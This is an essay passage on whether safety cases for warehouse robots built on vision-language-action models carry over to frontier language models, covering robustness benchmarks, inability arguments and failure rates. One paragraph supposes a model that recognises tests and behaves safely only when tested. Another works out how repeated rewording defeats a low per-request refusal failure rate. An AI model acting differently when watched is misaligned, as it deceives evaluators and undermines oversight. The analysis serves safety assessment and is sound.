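| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Objects and their layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

ΔWAM handles changes in starting position almost perfectly, but it handles new layouts worse than either 2025 model in the table. This weakness is not visible in its overall score of 87.8%. The VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen models overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time after a camera change. Ma and colleagues report a fall from 96.75% to 80.03% for a model without extra training for the altered tasks. In a warehouse, goods move every day, and a bumped camera bracket could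 matter more than a failed lamp.

When Fei and colleagues changed the layout by adding distracting objects, several models did almost as well as before, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object. This suggests that the models had partly memorised where it usually was. The resistance to lighting changes came from a second camera on the arm's wrist, which gave the models a close view. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. A manufacturer that removed the wrist camera to save money could lose much of that resistance.

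The scores for changed wording are the easiest to misread. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models often still went for the original object. The models had succeeded on reworded instructions largely by ignoring them. ΔWAM's 91.2% does not show whether it does the same, because rewording an instruction leaves the correct action unchanged. A spoken "stop" or "leave that box alone" therefore cannot count as a protective measure until somebody has tested instructions that require a different action.

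All these results come from simulation and measure whether the robot finished its task, not whether it did so safely. A successful grasp may still create a hazard, for example by pulling a box from under a leaning stack, while a failed grasp may be harmless. The experiments show which conditions a manufacturer needs to test, but the manufacturer cannot enter their success rates in the performance field of a safety claim.

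### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, face similar gaps, but their models have many more users and possible harms. Researchers have proposed safety cases for these models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews several proposals. One is to argue that a model cannot carry out some harmful task, which is called an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues have written a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, using capability tests as evidence.

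An inability argument resembles power and force limiting, which relies on a robot being too weak to injure anyone. Unlike a robot's motors, which do not grow stronger after the test, a language model may later succeed at a task it failed if somebody rewords the request, gives it better tools or trains it further. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and each new model needs new tests. Once a model can do the harmful task, its developer needs a different argument, for example that safeguards prevent misuse.

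Another approach is to argue that the AI adds little or no risk compared with existing practice. This is close to GAMAB, the French railway principle. The review points out that the existing human or automated system may never have had a formal assessment. If nobody knows how often human officials make serious errors in judging tenders, showing that an AI system is "no worse" is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

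The review gives three main reasons why traditional safety cases fit these models poorly. Developers discover many capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Testers often have no agreed correct answer to compare the output with. And a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control, or even notice, a change to that model. The review proposes a set of reusable argument patterns and a safety case that draws on live measurements. Its worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which has a defined task and known users, so the example is weaker evidence that the method would work for a model open to the public.

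### What carries over

Limiting how a system is used is the safety assurance practice that transfers most easily to general-purpose models. The tender system may run on a general-purpose model, but its owner can specify which documents it handles, who uses it and which decisions a person must check. The same model may need a much stricter safety case in a hospital.

Developers can also write down their assumptions and what would invalidate them. For example, a company could assume that its supplier has not changed the model, then check this by asking it the same few hundred questions every night. The check would catch a large change but might miss one that affects only rare requests.

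Methods for monitoring robots after release only partly apply to general-purpose models. If staff correct AI-written reports, the company can use the number of corrections as a safety performance indicator. But staff may overlook plausible errors, so the company also needs to check randomly chosen reports regularly to estimate how many errors staff miss.

A developer can release a model to a few users first and set thresholds for withdrawing it, as the manufacturer does with a new detector. This works only while the developer controls access, because no one can recall every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

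### What does not fit

A failure rate needs a defined denominator, which open-ended use doesn't provide. A robot manufacturer can count the people its robots fail to detect per encounter, and can estimate how many encounters a fleet will have. But the mix of requests to a public language model changes as users discover new things to ask, so an error rate measured last month may cover a different set of tasks from today's.

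A low failure rate is less reassuring when users are hostile. The detector's failure rate describes the risk to warehouse workers reasonably well because they do not search for postures it will miss. Suppose tests show that a general-purpose model obeys at most one dangerous request in 1,000. Someone who wants dangerous help can keep rewording the request. If each of 3,000 wordings had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of working, that person would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Limiting the number of attempts, or checking for repeated ones, may then reduce the risk more than a slightly lower failure rate would.

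Hazard analysis is also harder for general-purpose models. For a robot, engineers can work backwards from a crushed leg to a failed brake or a worker the robot didn't detect. A language model's output usually causes harm through what somebody does with it, and this can happen in many ways. ISO 21448 already calls for carmakers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, but carmakers know their products will be driven on roads. Developers of general-purpose models know less about how theirs will be used.

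Tests lose much of their value if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose a language model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test because they look artificial, but obeys one in 50 in ordinary use. The usual calculation would support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate at which it obeys such requests, and the true rate would be 20 times higher. More tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong figure. The robot's detector can also do better in tests than in the warehouse, for example because the volunteers wear new vests, but engineers can fix that by changing the vests. They may not know which signs of a test to remove when a language model can recognise them. Copies of real requests and records from actual use would help, though those records are available only after release.

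### How much weight the method can bear

People who favour the transfer can point out that safety engineering has never required a complete understanding of every part. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system protects the aircraft without any model of the pilot's mind. A certified sensor that can cut the power to a robot's wheels works whatever the VLA proposes, and a limit on force still applies when the instruction is strange. On this view, the blanks in the VLA's claim, which a benchmark score of 97% would have hidden, are useful because they show the manufacturer which decisions it must take away from the model.

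The opposing argument is that such protection requires a physical quantity to limit, such as speed, distance or force, and text has none. Even a robot can cause harm while passing every motion check. The VLA could slowly set a can of solvent beside a heater with nobody nearby, and the fire would start an hour later. A formal safety case might then make matters worse by presenting an unsupported claim as the result of engineering analysis, as happened with the Nimrod.

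Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on whether somebody can limit the consequences without relying on the model's judgement. This is often possible for a robot's movements, and it is possible for a language model when a person or a simple program checks each result before it has any effect. For a public model that answers any question from anyone, the assumptions and monitoring are still useful, but they are not yet enough to support a validity claim like the detector's.

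The warehouse can get much of what it wants by limiting the robot to tasks on a menu. Staff could close the aisle to people, then select "collect empty cardboard boxes" instead of typing instructions. The robot would place the boxes in a marked cage, put down anything heavier than 1 kg and stop if a certified sensor detected someone. The manufacturer could then define an error as leaving a box outside the cage or moving any other object. If the manufacturer ran 300 independent trials with different boxes and layouts and saw no error, it could claim with 95% confidence that the robot makes an error in at most one task in 100 under those conditions. Before adding plastic wrap to the menu, the manufacturer would have to repeat the hazard analysis and run new trials.
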